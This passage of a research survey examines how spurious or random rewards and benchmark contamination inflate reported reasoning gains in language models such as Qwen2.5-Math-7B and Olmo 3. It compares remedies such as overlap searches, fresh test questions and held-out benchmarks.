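Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions with 1 to 20 steps to test how models learn from problems that can't have been in their earlier training data. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning on 700 of these problems at a time and kept 300 for validation. The model improved steadily with correct rewards. Random rewards gave at most small, unstable gains, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model's performance.

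### Random rewards

Those experiments responded to the gains from random rewards, whose low baseline came up in the section on re-evaluations. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with other faulty rewards. Rewarding answers that matched a known wrong answer raised its MATH-500 score by 24.1 points, and rewarding any answer in the requested box raised it by 13.8, compared with 21.4 for random rewards and 29.1 for correct ones. (These figures differ slightly between versions of the paper.) Random rewards and rewards for wrong answers did little or nothing for most of the Llama and OLMo models they tried, and made some worse.

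Random rewards can change a model because the training method limits how far it pushes each token's probability. Once the probability has moved more than, say, 20% from its old value, the method stops pushing it further in that direction. A token that starts at 0.85 can fall by 20%, but it can't rise by 20%, because that would take it to 1.02. The limit therefore blocks some downward pushes on likely tokens but no upward ones. The pushes would otherwise cancel on average, so likely tokens become even more likely, and the model's existing habits grow stronger.

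Shao and colleagues identify one such habit as writing Python in a solution without running it. Before training, Qwen did this in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, and got 60.9% of those right, compared with 28% of the rest. (One of their tables gives 35% for the rest, which doesn't fit the overall accuracy of 49.4%.) Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with Python to over 90%. Making the untrained model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy to 64.4%. The same opening cut Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%.

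Wu and colleagues think the habit being strengthened is mostly recall of memorized answers. Their arithmetic test is weaker evidence for this than they suggest, because the newness of its problems isn't its only difference from MATH-500. The problems require long calculations with decimal answers, where writing Python without running it may not help, and answers were rewarded by how close they came instead of being marked right or wrong. New problems in the style of MATH-500 would be a better control. Shao and colleagues also report that Qwen kept its accuracy when they changed the numbers in familiar questions, which recall of the old answers can't explain. But recall and a useful habit could both contribute.

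The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) adds a third explanation, that strong models improve under random rewards regardless of contamination, and cites gains in models outside the Qwen family. It considers the question open because the studies use different prompts, settings and models. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that leaving out the usual instruction to box the answer can substantially shift the starting score of these Qwen models. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens, and the results differed sharply depending on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem.

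### Results from a single base model

Whatever the explanation, a gain on one Qwen model is weak evidence for a training method in general. The effect of changing the reward evidently depends on the base model, which is part of c, the rest of the recipe, in the notation of the first section. Starting both arms from the same contaminated model doesn't solve the problem, because training might help one arm retrieve answers that both have stored, which would look like better reasoning.

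Researchers can test a method on several model families and add an arm with random rewards, as *Spurious Rewards* recommends. On MATH-500, correct rewards beat no training by 29.1 points but beat random rewards by only 7.7. The smaller figure is the better estimate of how much the correctness of the rewards contributed for the model tested. Shao and colleagues also tried two published methods on Qwen and other families, one that rewards the model's most common answer and one that trains on a single example. Both consistently helped Qwen but often did nothing for the others.

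Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, prepared these models equally before comparing them. They first trained each model on a single solved problem. They then trained it on the test questions without the answers, rewarding whichever answer it gave most often. In published scores, fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B led the base model by 27 points on average. After this preparation, the lead nearly disappeared, although the version distilled from DeepSeek-R1 stayed ahead.

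They conclude that many reported gains come from familiarity with the task rather than better reasoning. That may be true, but their preparation itself involves a lot of reinforcement learning. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, rewarding the most common answer was enough to raise the same base model's score by 27.1 points. The preparation's results therefore show that a simple method can match most of the elaborate ones, but not that the gains from all of them are unreal.

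### From AIME 2024 to AIME 2025

Models trained before a new edition of a competition can't have seen its problems, so their scores on it can be compared with their scores on older editions. On AIME 2024, Shao and colleagues found that random and wrong rewards each raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points, while correct rewards raised it by 15.3. On AIME 2025, the rewards other than correct ones changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. One would expect this if those rewards mainly helped the model recall old problems.

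The gain could also have shrunk because the 2025 problems were harder. Better habits don't help a model with problems it can't solve under any circumstances, so gains shrink on a harder test even without contamination. The fall from 10.2 points to 4.5 is also small, at less than two problems out of 30. The smaller gains on AIME 2025 that Hochlehnert and colleagues took as a sign of overfitting are just as hard to interpret.

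Comparing arms helps with the first difficulty. If a model that had seen neither edition scored 5 points lower on the newer one, and the suspect model scored 15 points lower, the harder problems alone would probably not explain the extra 10 points. This assumes that, without prior exposure, the harder problems would have lowered both models' scores by about the same amount. The truncated questions are better evidence that Qwen had seen AIME 2024, because completing a question word for word doesn't depend on how hard it is to solve.

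### Duplicates in different words

Developers usually look for contamination by searching the training data for strings that also occur in the test. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, show how much this method misses. They searched Olmo 3's published training data (all of the later training data and a 1% sample of the pretraining data) for problems that match test questions in substance. A typical match asks for a function that flattens a nested list, as the test question does, but in different words.

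They found at least one such duplicate for every MBPP problem and for 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site. No single filter that developers describe in their own reports removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates, and all the filters together removed only 10.9% for CodeForces and 0.6% for MBPP.

The CodeForces figure is uncertain because a language model judged which pairs were duplicates. With 100 candidate pairs per problem, a judge that wrongly flags 1% of them would find at least one false duplicate for 63% of problems. The team reduced this risk by having a stronger model recheck the flagged pairs. The figure could also be too low, because the judge missed many real duplicates and the search covered little of the pretraining data.

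The search also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test in the reinforcement learning data for Olmo 3's Instruct version. The Olmo team has since corrected this. The finding doesn't directly concern the Think version, whose score appears in the first section, but it shows that even a careful and unusually open team can miss exact copies.

To measure the effect on scores, Spiesberger and colleagues tuned three base models on 10,000 examples each. In one arm, they replaced 500 of the examples with rewritten versions of half the puzzles in MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories. On the other half, which neither arm had seen in any form, the exposed models scored 11.4, 9.9 and 11.4 points higher.

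Using equal amounts of data did not protect the comparison here. However, the "natural" rate of duplication in this experiment is rather high. The team estimated from MBPP that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given test question, then applied that rate to 125 puzzles at once, so 5% of the tuning data resembled one benchmark. In the Olmo model, part of the lead also came from the unexposed arm getting worse late in training. Since the gain extended to unseen puzzles, the experiment is as much about training on the task as about contamination, and in practice there is no sharp line between the two.

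### What each remedy misses

*Benchmark Contamination* (2026) classifies kinds of contamination by the remedy that each one defeats. The same approach works for prior exposure in general.

| Remedy | What it handles well | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for overlap | Exact and nearly exact copies | Rewritten questions, task practice, secret training data |
| Questions written after the training cutoff | Copies of the questions | Task practice, changes in difficulty |
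| Private tests | Copies on the public web | Task practice, leaks, repeated selection on the test |
| Freshly generated variants | Memorized answers | Practice on the same template |
| A held-out benchmark, opened once | Selection of recipes on that test | Earlier contamination, task practice |
| Equal practice before testing | Unequal task practice | Memorized test questions |

An overlap search is most convincing when the data set is small enough to compare in full. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared all 1,535 of its training tasks with 3,251 test questions, about five million pairs, looking for shared strings, near-duplicates and similar meaning. But such a search covers only the new training data, and the same questions may have appeared in the base model's pretraining data. When both arms' data are available, researchers should search each arm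 separately and exclude any question found in either from both scores. Finding a question in the data doesn't show how much it helped. *LeakScale* (2026) addresses this problem by estimating the causal effect of exposure.

Questions written after one model's training cutoff can still end up in the training data of later models. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) uses a test whose creators kept the questions and answers off the public web until they published it in late 2025, and warns that such a test may be partly contaminated a few months later. The paper therefore also compares models with different training cutoffs. A test that stays private avoids contamination for longer, but outsiders can't check its questions for errors, and anyone who tests a model on a company's servers has to send the questions to that company.

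Testing on newly generated variants of a benchmark can miss the effect of training data that resembles it. In a separate experiment, Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the MuSR puzzles, and its accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88% on both halves. A fresh set of puzzles of the same kind would probably have shown a similar gain. Accuracy on a related test of detective stories, used as a control, stayed flat. The researchers recommend reporting a control benchmark like this alongside the main one, though theirs was weak because the model scored close to chance on it throughout.

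Equal practice has its own weakness, because someone has to choose the practice material. Wang and Heckel tuned a small Qwen model on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning data sets, and its MATH-500 score varied by more than 16 points depending on which set they used. A researcher could therefore favour one recipe, even by accident, by choosing material that suits it. Trying two or three practice sets would show whether the ranking depends on the choice.

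A held-out benchmark protects against selection only while no decision depends on it. If a team adjusts the mixture in response to the result and tests again, the held-out benchmark becomes another development benchmark. The single result will also be noisy if the test is small, so the team has to choose a large enough test in advance. A team studying code and reasoning could develop the mixture on published logic and science tests, fix the recipe, and only then run a law or analogy test that nobody on the team has used.
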